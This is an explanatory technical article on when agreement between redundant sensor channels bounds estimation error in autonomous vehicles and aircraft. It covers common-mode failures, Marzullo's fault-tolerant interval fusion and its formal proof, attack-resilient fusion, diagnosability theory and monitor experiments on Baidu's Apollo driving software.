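# When agreement between redundant perception channels guarantees a bounded error

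## What agreement between channels can and cannot show

Automated cars, aircraft and other machines often measure the same quantity in more than one way. A car may judge its distance to an obstacle with both a stereo camera, which compares two images, and a lidar, which times the reflection of laser pulses. This redundancy lets one instrument take over when another stops working, and it lets a program treat a mismatch between their outputs as a sign of trouble. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, list stereo vision and lidar as alternative ways to get a three-dimensional picture of a scene. They also describe the common "M-of-N" rule, which accepts a piece of information once enough sources agree on it.

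Comparing sensors with each other doesn't require ground truth, meaning a trusted record of the true state of the world for measuring a sensor's error. A car on the road has no such record. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, note that the true value of a physical quantity is generally unknown, so measurement engineers estimate uncertainty instead of accuracy. Agreement between sensors can substitute for the missing record only under an extra assumption about how the sensors fail, and a short piece of algebra shows which assumption.

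### Channels, bounds and faults

A channel is a sensor together with the software that turns its signal into an estimate of some quantity. Let x be the true distance to a stopped car ahead. Channel 1 outputs z₁ = 40.0 m and channel 2 outputs z₂ = 40.6 m. Each channel's error is the difference between its estimate and x. Since x is unknown in the vehicle, the errors are unknown too.

Designers choose two numbers in advance. The error bound ε is the furthest a correctly working channel's output may be from the true value, here 0.5 m for both channels. The agreement tolerance τ is the largest difference between the channels that still counts as agreement, here 1.0 m. A monitor, a program that checks a stated condition during operation, finds a difference of 0.6 m and reports that the channels agree.

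A channel is faulty at a given moment if its error exceeds its bound at that moment, whatever the cause. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, use the word in a similarly wide sense, because a neural network with no defect in its code or hardware can still give a wrong answer for an input unlike its training data. The older usage in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), separates the "fault", which is the cause of the trouble, from the "error", which is the incorrect state that results, and the "failure", which is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. Only the size of the deviation matters when comparing distances, so a lidar with a cracked lens and a lidar whose software mistakes spray for a bumper are equally faulty if both are a metre off.

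### What a disagreement proves

Suppose that both channels are within their bounds. The gap between two estimates cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the truth, so

|z₁ − z₂| ≤ |z₁ − x| + |x − z₂| ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

If the estimates differ by more than 2ε, at least one channel is faulty. For the stopped car, readings of 40.0 m and 41.3 m would prove a fault wherever the car stood. The argument requires no probabilities or knowledge of how the sensors work, but both channels must measure the same distance at the same moment.

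This is detection, which means noticing that some channel is faulty. Identification means determining which one, and two channels cannot do it by comparison alone. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) apply a theorem from the diagnosis of multiprocessor computers. To identify up to t faulty units by having them test one another, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units, among other conditions. Two units are therefore too few to identify even one fault. Masking means producing a correct output despite a fault. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy, so practical designs usually combine it with detection.

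The tolerance τ affects how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Two correct channels on opposite sides of the truth can differ by as much as 2ε, so a monitor with τ below 2ε will sometimes flag a correct pair. Setting τ to at least 2ε removes those false alarms. The monitor then belongs to the weakest class of deterministic test that Antonante and colleagues define in their 2022 paper, which passes when nothing in its scope is faulty and may pass or fail otherwise. They describe this class as the easiest to implement in practice.

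### What an agreement proves if one channel is good

An agreement proves something only with an added premise: at least one of the two channels is within ε of the truth. Suppose it is channel 1. Then

|z₂ − x| ≤ |z₂ − z₁| + |z₁ − x| ≤ τ + ε.

Swapping the labels gives the same result if channel 2 is the good one. Either way, both estimates lie within ε + τ of the true value. The midpoint m = (z₁ + z₂)/2 does better, since it is at most τ/2 from whichever channel is good:

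|m − x| ≤ |m − z₁| + |z₁ − x| ≤ τ/2 + ε.

For the stopped car, both readings are within 1.5 m of the true distance, and their midpoint, 40.3 m, is within 1.0 m of it. A monitor that uses the observed difference of 0.6 m instead of the full tolerance can tighten the midpoint's error bound to 0.8 m. If channel 1 is good, the car is between 39.5 m and 40.5 m away; if channel 2 is good, it is between 40.1 m and 41.1 m away. Together these ranges run from 39.5 m to 41.1 m, which is 40.3 m give or take 0.8 m. This interval is sound, meaning that it always contains the true value when the stated assumptions hold. No narrower interval would be sound, because the car could be at either end.

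One of the two channels may be faulty even when they agree. If the car is 39.6 m away, channel 2 is off by a metre, twice its allowance, yet the monitor still reports agreement. The result limits how far off a faulty channel can be while it agrees with a good one. A smaller τ tightens that limit but causes more false alarms once τ falls below 2ε.

### The common offset

The comparison itself cannot supply the premise that one channel is good. Add the same offset b to both readings, and the difference does not move:

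(z₁ + b) − (z₂ + b) = z₁ − z₂.

An offset shared by two channels cancels in their difference, so any function of that difference has the same value with or without the offset. Adding more channels that share the offset does not change this, and neither does a longer record, because the offset cancels in every pairwise difference at every moment.

Readings of 40.0 m and 40.6 m fit all of the following cases:

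| True distance | Error of channel 1 | Error of channel 2 | Faulty channels | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2 m | −0.2 m | +0.4 m | none | +0.1 m |
| 39.6 m | +0.4 m | +1.0 m | channel 2 | +0.7 m |
| 30.2 m | +9.8 m | +10.4 m | both | +10.1 m |

The monitor receives exactly the same numbers in all three rows. The premise holds in the top two, where the midpoint is within 0.8 m of the truth, but fails in the bottom row, where the midpoint is more than ten metres off.

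*On Redundant Observability* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks on sensors, gives a general form of this argument. Errors are undetectable if the readings they produce equal the error-free readings of some other true state. For example, if both channels share a 10 m offset, a car at 30.2 m produces the same readings as a car at 40.2 m would with no offset. If only one of two otherwise perfect channels is off, the readings differ, and no single true distance could account for both. Whether a comparison can detect an error therefore depends on how many channels err together.

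A cleverer formula for comparing two channels does not reveal an offset they share. Engineers who design fault detectors usually construct a residual, a signal that stays at zero as long as none of the faults it monitors occurs. To do this, they have to cancel the unknown true state x. If both channels report x directly, the only linear combinations that cancel it are multiples of z₁ − z₂. These also cancel the common offset, because it enters both readings just as x does. In *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, Nyberg (1997) shows that whether a fault is detectable depends on the system and not on the particular residual. To detect the shared offset, designers therefore have to change what the system measures or learn more about the system.

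### Common causes and independence

Real faults seldom add the same error to two sensors, but an agreement check misses them whenever the two errors stay within τ of each other. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the main automotive safety standard, gives an example with two temperature sensors. The system treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both sensors fail but their readings stay less than 5 °C apart, the system does not detect the failure.

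The standard calls this a common mode failure, a special case of failure from a common cause. A common cause is one condition that makes several channels faulty together, such as fog, ice, a shared design error or shared training data. In an example from Antonante and colleagues, two object classifiers trained on similar data report the same wrong label, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake. Coincident failure is the broader term for two or more channels being faulty at the same time, whether through a common cause or by chance.

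Avižienis and colleagues write that faults with a common cause generally lead to errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart, while unrelated faults usually lead to distinct errors, but they allow for exceptions to both. Fog might shorten one channel's estimate and lengthen another's, so comparing the two would reveal the error. Two unrelated defects might also happen to produce matching errors.

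Two channels are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. In the automotive industry, failures are called dependent when this product gives the wrong probability, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on certifying large aircraft, defines redundancy as the presence of "more than one independent means" of performing a function. It also treats a set of failures as a single failure if they cannot be shown to be independent. Two sensors that ice can disable together would therefore not count as redundant protection against ice.

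The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of protection. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws this conclusion for automated vehicles, where different sensors often preserve different parts of the required information. It recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers.

### Why a high detection rate is not enough

In an automated vehicle, the channels send estimates to a controller, the controller moves the vehicle, and the movement changes what the channels measure next. A safety proof concerns this whole loop. To show that the vehicle always stops short of an obstacle, the proof needs a limit on how wrong the estimates can be. A perception contract formally states that limit. Engineers either prove or assume that perception meets the contract, and the controller's proof then relies on it. According to *Towards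 Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), such contracts assume a bound on the estimator's accuracy that is sufficient to verify the behaviour of the whole loop. Under the main theorem of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the corrected system stays safe if its perception conforms to the contract.

In the stopped-car example, a controller might subtract the 0.8 m bound from the 40.3 m midpoint and plan to stop within 39.5 m. That plan is safe in the top two rows of the table, but in the bottom row the vehicle hits the obstacle after 30.2 m.

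Designers often describe a monitor by its detection rate, the share of faults that set off an alarm, but the contract requires a statement about the case where there is no alarm. *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* (Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, 2011) shows how much the two can differ. It models an aircraft with two identical altitude sensors and a monitor that raises an alarm if their readings differ by more than 9 m. A fault adds a fixed bias to a sensor's pressure reading, equivalent to roughly 28 m of altitude. The monitor detects faults with probability 0.9995, and the probability that a fault is present and undetected is one in a million.

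Nearly all of that one-in-a-million chance of an undetected fault comes from both sensors being biased at once. Wheeler and colleagues' equation for the difference between the sensors subtracts the second fault from the first, so two equal biases cancel and leave only noise. The alarm then goes off only at its ordinary false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The overall figures look good because they assume that the sensors fail independently, each with a probability of about one in a thousand, which makes double faults rare. If ice biased both sensors together on one occasion in ten thousand, undetected faults would be about a hundred times as common, but the detection rate would still be around 95%.

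Current designs also treat agreement as a reason for trust. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that compares the objects found by several AI perception models in a zone around the vehicle. The monitor raises a safety flag if the objects' attributes differ by more than tolerances taken from a hazard analysis, and a majority check decides which outputs count as reliable enough to combine. The flag is good evidence of an error. But the majority can still be wrong if its models make the same mistake, and their agreement cannot rule that out.

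### Two kinds of premise

One way to fill the gap is to assume that at most f channels (the fault limit) are faulty at the same time. For two channels, f = 1 means that at least one is within ε, and the bounds above are guaranteed as long as this holds. Similar theorems exist for larger sets of channels.

The support for a fault limit has to come from outside the comparison, sometimes from a proof about one channel. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a classical lidar algorithm that is certain to detect any obstacle taller than a threshold, which rises with distance and depends on the settings of the sensor and the algorithm. A safety layer uses this detector to override a machine-learning system that misses an obstacle. The guarantee covers only the existence of an obstacle, and the only override is a full stop. If a channel had a proved bound ε on its distance error, comparing it with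 an unproved channel would not tighten that bound, but it would give the unproved channel a bound of ε + τ.

The other kind of premise is a probability of coincident failure. If the channels agree and the midpoint is nevertheless off by more than ε + τ/2, both channels must be faulty, so

P(agreement and midpoint error above ε + τ/2) ≤ P(both channels faulty).

Any upper limit on the right-hand side, the probability that both channels are faulty at once, also limits the left-hand side. If the channels fail independently and each is faulty one time in a thousand, that probability is one in a million. When faults have a common cause, engineers can't simply multiply the individual probabilities and have to estimate the joint probability another way.

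In practice, a fault limit can be false too. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "fault assumption coverage" for how well a design's assumptions about faults match the faults that occur. One shortfall they list is common-mode failure in a system whose designers assumed independence. An engineer who assumes f = 1 for a camera and a lidar still needs a reason to think bad weather won't make both fail.

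## Worst-case theorems that assume a limit on faults

If engineers assume a limit on how many channels are faulty, they can bound the error for any number of channels, even when some disagree. The standard method comes from *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), a paper on programs that control physical processes such as a chemical reaction vessel. Its worst-case theorems hold for every possible combination of faulty readings, as long as no more than f of the n channels are faulty.

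### Marzullo's interval

Marzullo replaces each sensor's single number with an interval that contains the true value whenever the sensor is correct, and calls the result an abstract sensor. If a channel outputs z with error bound ε, its interval runs from z − ε to z + ε.

The interval can also be widened to allow for delay. If a quantity such as the temperature in a vessel cannot change faster than a known rate, the extra width is that rate multiplied by the age of the reading. For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.05 s old would need up to 1.5 m of extra width. The channels then do not have to measure at exactly the same moment, but the designer has to know how fast the measured quantity can change.

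A control program that receives intervals also needs different rules. Marzullo's example is a relief valve that must open when the pressure exceeds a maximum. The safe rule is to open the valve if any pressure in the interval exceeds the maximum, so the valve will sometimes open unnecessarily.

To combine n intervals, the algorithm looks for points that lie in at least n − f of them. It sorts all the endpoints and sweeps from left to right with a counter, adding one at each lower end and subtracting one after each upper end. The left edge of the result is the first point where the counter reaches n − f. A sweep from the right finds the right edge in the same way.

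If four channels give the intervals [10, 14], [11, 15], [12, 16] and [17, 19], and f = 1, the algorithm finds the points that lie in at least three intervals. The counter reaches 1 at 10, 2 at 11 and 3 at 12. It drops back to 2 just after 14 and never reaches 3 again, so the fused interval is [12, 14].

The sweep is sound because, if at most f channels are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The true value is therefore one of the points that the sweep finds, so it lies in the interval from the leftmost such point to the rightmost.

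If f = 0, the result is the overlap of all the intervals. If f = n − 1, it is the smallest interval that covers them all. The earlier two-channel result for the stopped car is an example of the second case. There, n = 2 and f = 1, and the intervals [39.5, 40.5] and [40.1, 41.1] give [39.5, 41.1].

### The machine-checked proof

Marzullo's paper treats soundness briefly. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, proves it in full with PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof rests on two axioms about the sensors:

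- If a sensor is not faulty, its interval contains the actual value.
- The number of faulty sensors is at most f.

In the PVS proof, the set of faulty sensors is arbitrary, so the proof covers a broken wire, a software error and a misleading scene. The second axiom implies that at least n − f sensors are good. By the first axiom, the actual value x therefore lies in at least n − f intervals.

It remains to show that the left edge exists and doesn't lie to the right of x. Let L be the largest lower end that is no greater than x. Any interval that contains x must start at or before L and end at or after x, so it also contains L. At least n − f intervals therefore contain L, which makes L a candidate for the left edge. The algorithm picks the leftmost candidate, which cannot be greater than x. The argument for the right edge is symmetric.

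A machine-checked proof leaves almost no doubt that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it provides no evidence for the axioms. An engineer who uses the theorem still has to show that each channel's ε is right when the channel works, and that no more than f channels fail together.

### How wide the interval can be

A sound interval can still be too wide for a controller to use. With two channels and f = 1, readings a kilometre apart give a fused interval a kilometre long, which contains the true value if at least one channel is correct.

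The maximum width of the fused interval depends on how n compares with f. Its left and right edges each lie in at least n − f of the n intervals, so at least n − 2f intervals contain both edges. Each of these intervals also contains everything between the edges, so the fused interval is no wider than any of them.

If fewer than half the channels are faulty (n ≥ 2f + 1), there is at least one shared interval, so the fused interval is no wider than some channel's interval. As Rushby points out, that channel could be faulty and its interval enormously wide. If fewer than a third are faulty (n ≥ 3f + 1), there are at least f + 1 shared intervals, so at least one must belong to a correct channel.

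In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee prove that if fewer than half the channels are faulty, the fused interval is no wider than the sum of the widths of the two widest correct intervals. This holds because each end of the fused interval lies in at least one correct interval, and every correct interval contains the true value. Suppose the correct intervals are [0, 2] and [2, 4] and the faulty one is [−50, 50]. The fused interval is then [0, 4], which is wider than either correct interval but far narrower than the faulty one.

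| Number of channels | Limit on the width of the fused interval |
|---|---|
| n ≥ f + 1 | none |
| n ≥ 2f + 1 | the width of some channel's interval, possibly a faulty one; also the two widest correct intervals added together |
| n ≥ 3f + 1 | the width of some correct channel's interval |

Ivanov and colleagues also write that the interval may miss the true value once f reaches half of n. That conflicts with Rushby's proof that the interval contains the true value, which requires only that f is less than n and that no more than f channels are faulty. When f is half of n or more, only the guarantee on the interval's width is lost.

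If the designer fixes the same ε for every channel in advance, every interval has width 2ε, so a faulty channel can't output an unusually wide one. With n ≥ 2f + 1, the fused interval is then at most 2ε wide and its midpoint is within ε of the truth, which is the error bound a single working channel is supposed to meet.

Detectable failures are easier to tolerate. If a sensor reports its own failure, the algorithm can discard that sensor and reduce both n and f by one. Marzullo's method tolerates up to n − 1 failures when all of them are detectable in this way.

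### Certifying with f + 1 channels and masking with 2f + 1

Certifying an estimate, meaning guaranteeing its error bound, takes fewer channels than masking does. Suppose f + 1 channels all agree with one another to within τ. At most f of them can be faulty, so at least one is within ε of the truth. As with two channels, it follows that all f + 1 estimates are within ε + τ of the truth, and the midpoint between the highest and the lowest is within ε + τ/2.

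This guarantee applies only when the channels agree. In a system with exactly f + 1 channels, a single faulty channel can break the agreement and leave the system without a certified estimate. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that can stop at any time, but it usually isn't for an aircraft in flight.

Masking is possible with 2f + 1 channels, because at least f + 1 of them are good. The good ones agree with one another if τ is at least 2ε, so an agreeing group of f + 1 always exists. Any such group, even one that includes faulty channels, contains at least one good channel.

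Marzullo's interval gives a tighter bound than a group of agreeing readings because it uses all the readings. With τ = 2ε, the midpoint of an agreeing group may be off by as much as 2ε, while the midpoint of the fused interval is off by at most ε.

The extra precision comes from knowing which channels are correct. In the example of the stopped car, two channels read 40.0 m and 40.6 m. Suppose a radar with the same ε of 0.5 m is added and reads 45.0 m, which differs from both of the other readings by more than 2ε. If at most one channel is faulty, it must be the radar, so the other two are correct. The true distance then lies in both of their intervals, between 40.1 m and 40.5 m.

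Adding the radar lowers the bound on the midpoint's error from 0.8 m to 0.2 m, even though the radar's reading is far off. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that there is no second fault.

### The jump problem

A small change in one reading can cause a large change in Marzullo's interval. If the last interval in the four-channel example changes from [17, 19] to [14.5, 17.5], the points between 14.5 and 15 now lie in three intervals, as do the points between 12 and 14. The fused interval has to cover both ranges, so it becomes [12, 15].

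The points between 14 and 14.5 lie in only two intervals and can't be the true value if f = 1. Marzullo includes them anyway so that the control program always receives a single interval.

If the last interval slides slowly to the left, the result stays at [12, 14] until that interval's lower end reaches 15, then jumps to [12, 15]. Rushby warns that the jump could send a "thump" through the control software to the motors or valves, and might even make the controlled machine unsafe.

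Rushby recommends a different function, which Schmid and Schossmaier published in 2001. It returns the interval from the (f + 1)-th largest lower end to the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end. In the example, this interval runs from 12, the second-largest lower end, to 15, the second-smallest upper end.

| Fourth interval | Marzullo | Schmid and Schossmaier |
|---|---|---|
| [17, 19] | [12, 14] | [12, 15] |
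| [15.01, 17.01] | [12, 14] | [12, 15] |
| [15, 17] | [12, 15] | [12, 15] |
| [14.5, 17.5] | [12, 15] | [12, 15] |

This function is sound under the same two axioms. At least one of the f + 1 largest lower ends belongs to a good channel, so it is no greater than the true value. The (f + 1)-th largest is the smallest of these, so it is no greater than the true value either. The same reasoning applies to the upper edge.

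If no input endpoint moves by more than some small amount, neither edge of the result moves by more than that amount, which is called a Lipschitz condition. According to Rushby, Schmid and Schossmaier showed that their interval always contains Marzullo's and that any fusion function with the Lipschitz property must produce an interval at least as wide as theirs. Their interval has the same worst-case width as Marzullo's but can be somewhat wider in ordinary cases, as in the top row of the table.

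### When the fault limit is wrong

The intervals in the earlier example were [10, 14], [11, 15], [12, 16] and [17, 19]. If the true value is 18, the fourth channel is correct and the other three, centred on 12, 13 and 14, share an error of roughly five units. With f = 1, Marzullo's algorithm still outputs [12, 14], which misses the true value by four units. Schmid and Schossmaier's function gives [12, 15], which also misses it.

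Under a rule in Marzullo's paper, any sensor whose interval doesn't overlap the fused interval must be faulty. Here the rule picks out the fourth channel, the only correct one. If the system then discards that channel, the remaining three agree well and their readings show no sign of a problem. One aircraft's computers rejected its only correct sensor in a similar way.

If at most one channel were faulty, it would have to be the fourth, so the algorithm's conclusion follows from its assumption. As with two channels that share an offset, no other way of combining the same readings could reveal that the conclusion is wrong.

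A more cautious assumption, f = 2, gives [11, 15], which still excludes 18. Only f = 3 gives an interval that contains 18, [10, 19], but there is then no limit on how wide the interval could be.

The readings can sometimes show that f is too low. If the intervals were [10, 14], [11, 15], [17, 19] and [18, 20], no point would lie in three of them. By Rushby's theorem, such a point must exist if at most one channel is faulty, so at least two would have to be faulty. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that f is high enough, because three channels that share an error produce no contradiction.

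Marzullo asks the designer to build abstract sensors that fail independently, and concedes that this may be difficult. The soundness proof uses only the count f and doesn't assume independence, but independence is the usual reason for believing that a small f is realistic.

### Several dimensions, temporary faults and attacks

Many channels report more than one number, such as an object's position in three dimensions. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) extends the method to boxes and spheres. The fused box is the smallest one that covers every region where at least n − f boxes overlap. It is sound for the same reason as before, but keeping it small takes more sensors. In d dimensions, n must exceed 2df to guarantee that the fused box is no larger than one of the original boxes, so tolerating one fault in three dimensions takes seven sensors. For spheres,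 n must exceed (d + 1)f, so the same case takes five.

If all the boxes have the same size and orientation, the requirement drops back to n ≥ 2f + 1 in any number of dimensions, and the algorithm can treat each axis separately. In general, treating the axes separately can waste information, because a sensor that reports an impossible x-coordinate should usually be ignored on y and z too.

Marzullo first assumes that a failed sensor stays failed, but real sensors often recover. If different sensors fail at different moments and the program reads them one after another, it might read each one while it is faulty. More than f of the collected readings could then be wrong, even though no more than f sensors are faulty at any instant. Marzullo therefore requires that no more than f sensors in total are faulty while the program collects a full set of readings.

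In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017), Park, Ivanov and colleagues give each sensor its own allowance for temporary faults, such as a satellite receiver losing its signal in a tunnel. The allowance consists of an error bound, a length of time and a maximum number of faulty readings within that time. From these allowances, they build an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true value and has a limited width. They separately test for sensors that exceed their allowance by recording, over time, which pairs of sensors disagree.

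Some manufacturers publish such allowances. For sensors without one, Park and colleagues choose the numbers from training data, and they demonstrate this method on an unmanned ground vehicle. The guarantee then holds only while the sensor behaves no worse than it did in that data.

Worst-case theorems already allow for an attacker who controls some of the sensors. Ivanov and colleagues study one who tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible without being detected. If the attacker controls at most f of the n sensors, where f is less than n/2, the interval still contains the true value, but the attacker can make it less useful by widening it.

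Precise sensors are the most valuable targets for an attacker, because attacking the sensors with the narrowest intervals can produce the widest fused interval possible for that number of attacked sensors. Attacking the sensors with the widest intervals does not increase the worst-case width, because those sensors could have produced an equally wide fused interval without any attack.

The order in which sensors send their readings also matters. In many vehicles, all sensors send over a shared connection that every component can read, so an attacker who sends last can see the correct intervals and place the false ones for the greatest effect. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors send first, so that an attacker who controls one of them has seen as few correct intervals as possible.

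Their analysis still assumes a limit on how many sensors an attacker controls. A single weakness in software that all the sensors share could let an attacker control all of them, and the fused interval would then offer no protection.

### Agreement among computers

Some systems have several computers that each combine the same sensor readings. A faulty sensor or connection may send different values to different computers, which can then reach different results. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues) describes how the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm addresses this problem.

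Each computer starts as in Marzullo's method, by finding the stretches that lie in at least n − f intervals. It then takes the midpoint of each stretch and averages the midpoints, giving each one a weight equal to the number of intervals that overlap there. In an example from Ao and colleagues, one computer receives five intervals, of which one may be faulty: [0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5] and [2.7, 6.7]. Three stretches lie in at least four intervals:

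| Stretch | Midpoint | Number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 2.7 to 2.8 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 3.00 | 4 |

The weighted average is (4 × 2.10 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.00) / 13, or about 2.63. The algorithm outputs this average and the interval [1.5, 3.2].

Ao and colleagues use "accuracy" for the distance from the true value and "precision" for the largest disagreement between the computers. They prove a bound on precision for the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, limiting how far apart the outputs of two working computers can be.

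In an older method by Mahaney and Schneider, the computers exchange their estimates in repeated rounds. Ao and colleagues report that this can make the disagreement between the computers as small as desired, but the bound on their distance from the truth never shrinks below the error of the initial readings.

Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, prove a trade-off between the two goals when each is measured as an average squared distance. If only agreement matters, it is optimal for every computer to output the same constant and ignore the sensors. They also derive a limit on how well any algorithm can do on the two goals combined. That limit assumes that the readings of faulty sensors are independent of the true value and of each other, which rules out an error that several sensors share.

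### Comparing unlike modules

Modules in perception software often measure different quantities. For instance, a satellite receiver gives an absolute position, while a program that compares successive camera images gives the vehicle's movement between them. Engineers can still check whether such outputs are consistent, and a theory from the 1960s describes what they can conclude from the results.

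Preparata, Metze and Chien developed a model for computers whose processors test one another. Antonante and colleagues describe it in their 2020 paper. A good processor always gives the right verdict on the processor it tests, while a faulty one may give any verdict. The full list of verdicts is called the syndrome. A system is t-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies every faulty processor when at most t are faulty.

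A t-diagnosable system needs at least 2t + 1 processors. Each processor must also have at least t others testing it, and the tests must connect the system well enough that no large group of processors is cut off from the rest. A ring of five processors, each testing the next, has enough processors for t = 2, but each has only one tester, so the ring is only 1-diagnosable.

Suppose that processor 5 reports a fault in processor 1 and that every other test passes. Processor 1 may be the only faulty one, but processor 2 could be faulty as well, because only processor 1 tests it and a faulty processor's test results are unreliable. Both cases can produce the same syndrome.

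For perception modules, a comparison takes the place of a test. In their 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues define three kinds of comparison according to how much its result reveals:

- An ideal comparison, which they call a deterministic OR, fails whenever at least one of the things it checks is faulty.
- A "Weak-OR" comparison also fails when some but not all of them are faulty. If all of them are faulty, it may pass, because the faults may match.
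- A "Weaker-OR" comparison is the weakest class, mentioned earlier. Its only guarantee is that it passes when nothing is faulty.

The theory of self-testing processors also applies to pairwise comparisons of the Weak-OR kind. A check on two distances doesn't quite fit this description because a faulty channel can agree with a correct one, as the stopped car showed. If the tolerance is 2ε, a comparison with a correct channel is certain to expose an error only when the error exceeds 3ε, so errors between ε and 3ε may go unnoticed. An engineer who wants to use the diagnosis theorem for distances must therefore either accept errors of up to 3ε or show that errors between ε and 3ε don't occur.

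### Experiments with a driving system

Antonante and colleagues tested their approach on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They ran it in LGSVL, a driving simulator that supplies the ground truth. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a lidar, a camera and a radar, and a fourth module fuses the results.

For each of the four outputs, the monitor considers three kinds of failure: a missed or imaginary obstacle, a position more than 2.5 m off, and a wrong label. The four outputs form six pairs, and each pair has one test for each kind of failure, for a total of 18. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds in ten scenarios, including an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and a cyclist at an intersection, with variations in weather and time of day.

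How many failures the system is guaranteed to identify depends on which kind of comparison the engineers assume:

| Assumption about the tests | Failures that the monitor is guaranteed to identify |
|---|---|
| Deterministic OR | up to 5 |
| Weak-OR | up to 3 |
| Weaker-OR | 0 |

All three rows have the same modules, cameras and lidar. They differ only in the assumption about matching faults and missed faults, so that assumption explains the entire difference between five and nothing.

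In the experiments, the deterministic monitor used the Weaker-OR assumption, so it had no guarantee. It looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the failed tests and ignores the tests that pass. The position test did not strictly meet even this assumption. It fails when two positions differ by 2.5 m or more, so two acceptable positions 2 m off in opposite directions would fail it. A position 3 m off would pass if the other sensor were 1 m off in the same direction.

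The best method they tried overall was a probabilistic model that learned from data how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm. It correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, compared with 91.1% for the deterministic monitor. Most possible failures are absent most of the time, so these figures overstate how well the methods find failures. In the same tests, about 85% of the failures the probabilistic model reported were real (its precision), and it found about 67% of the failures that were present (its recall).

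Antonante and colleagues checked the theorem in a separate experiment. They generated a random 4-diagnosable system with ten possible failures and Weak-OR tests, then tried every combination of failures and test results. The deterministic method made no mistakes when there were fewer than four failures. The guarantee held because the system was generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which the driving software did not satisfy.

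In another scenario, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. The radar detects it and the camera doesn't, so the test that compares them fails and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 8.43 m/s, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

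As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. Both the lidar and the camera miss it, so their outputs agree that the road is clear. Every test passes, and the monitor's alarm stops while the deer is still in front of the car. The alarm returns only when the deer comes back into the radar's view.

The camera and the lidar missed the same deer at the same time, even though they are different instruments and the software processes their signals with different neural networks. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could keep track of obstacles detected earlier, since a deer is unlikely to vanish. That would help here because the radar had already detected the deer, but it would not help if no sensor had.

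Comparisons over time can add information in other cases. Antonante and colleagues prove that combining several moments into one larger diagnosis problem never reduces the number of failures the monitor can identify. However, the larger problem counts a failure separately at each moment, so a fault that lasts for two moments counts as two failures, and an error that is both shared and lasting quickly reaches the limit on faults.

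### What a fault limit means for learned channels

For a simple sensor, ε may come from the manufacturer's specification, and a fault is a departure from it. A neural network that estimates distance usually has no such specification. Its developers can measure its errors on test data and choose an ε that covers, say, 99.9% of them. The network then counts as faulty on any input where its error exceeds ε.

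For three learned channels, assuming f = 1 means assuming that no scene in the intended area of use makes two of them exceed their error bounds together. A count of past hardware breakdowns provides little support for this assumption. The evidence has to come from how the channels behave on the same scenes, since a scene that is difficult for one network may be difficult for the others.

Designers can make the claim easier to satisfy by choosing a larger ε. In the example with a true value of 18, widening all four intervals by 4 on each side gives [6, 18], [7, 19], [8, 20] and [13, 23]. All four now contain 18. The fused interval for f = 1 is [8, 19], which is sound but 11 units wide instead of 2. A learned channel with rare, very large errors may need an ε so large that the fused interval is useless to a controller.

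*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that only one fault is present at any time. The fault can be a damaged sensor or a neural network that makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The method predicts the results of a set of reliability tests under each possible fault, then compares these predictions with the actual results. One test uses the number of distinctive points found in a camera image. The method can also choose movements that make the possible faults easier to tell apart, and in the paper's demonstration a space robot turns itself to do this.

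That assumption differs from Marzullo's f = 1, because Han and colleagues count fault scenarios and Marzullo counts channels. One of their scenarios, a scene with too few visual features, could affect several camera-based channels at once. An engineer who has good reason to expect only one fault scenario at a time still can't set f to 1 without checking how many channels each scenario affects.

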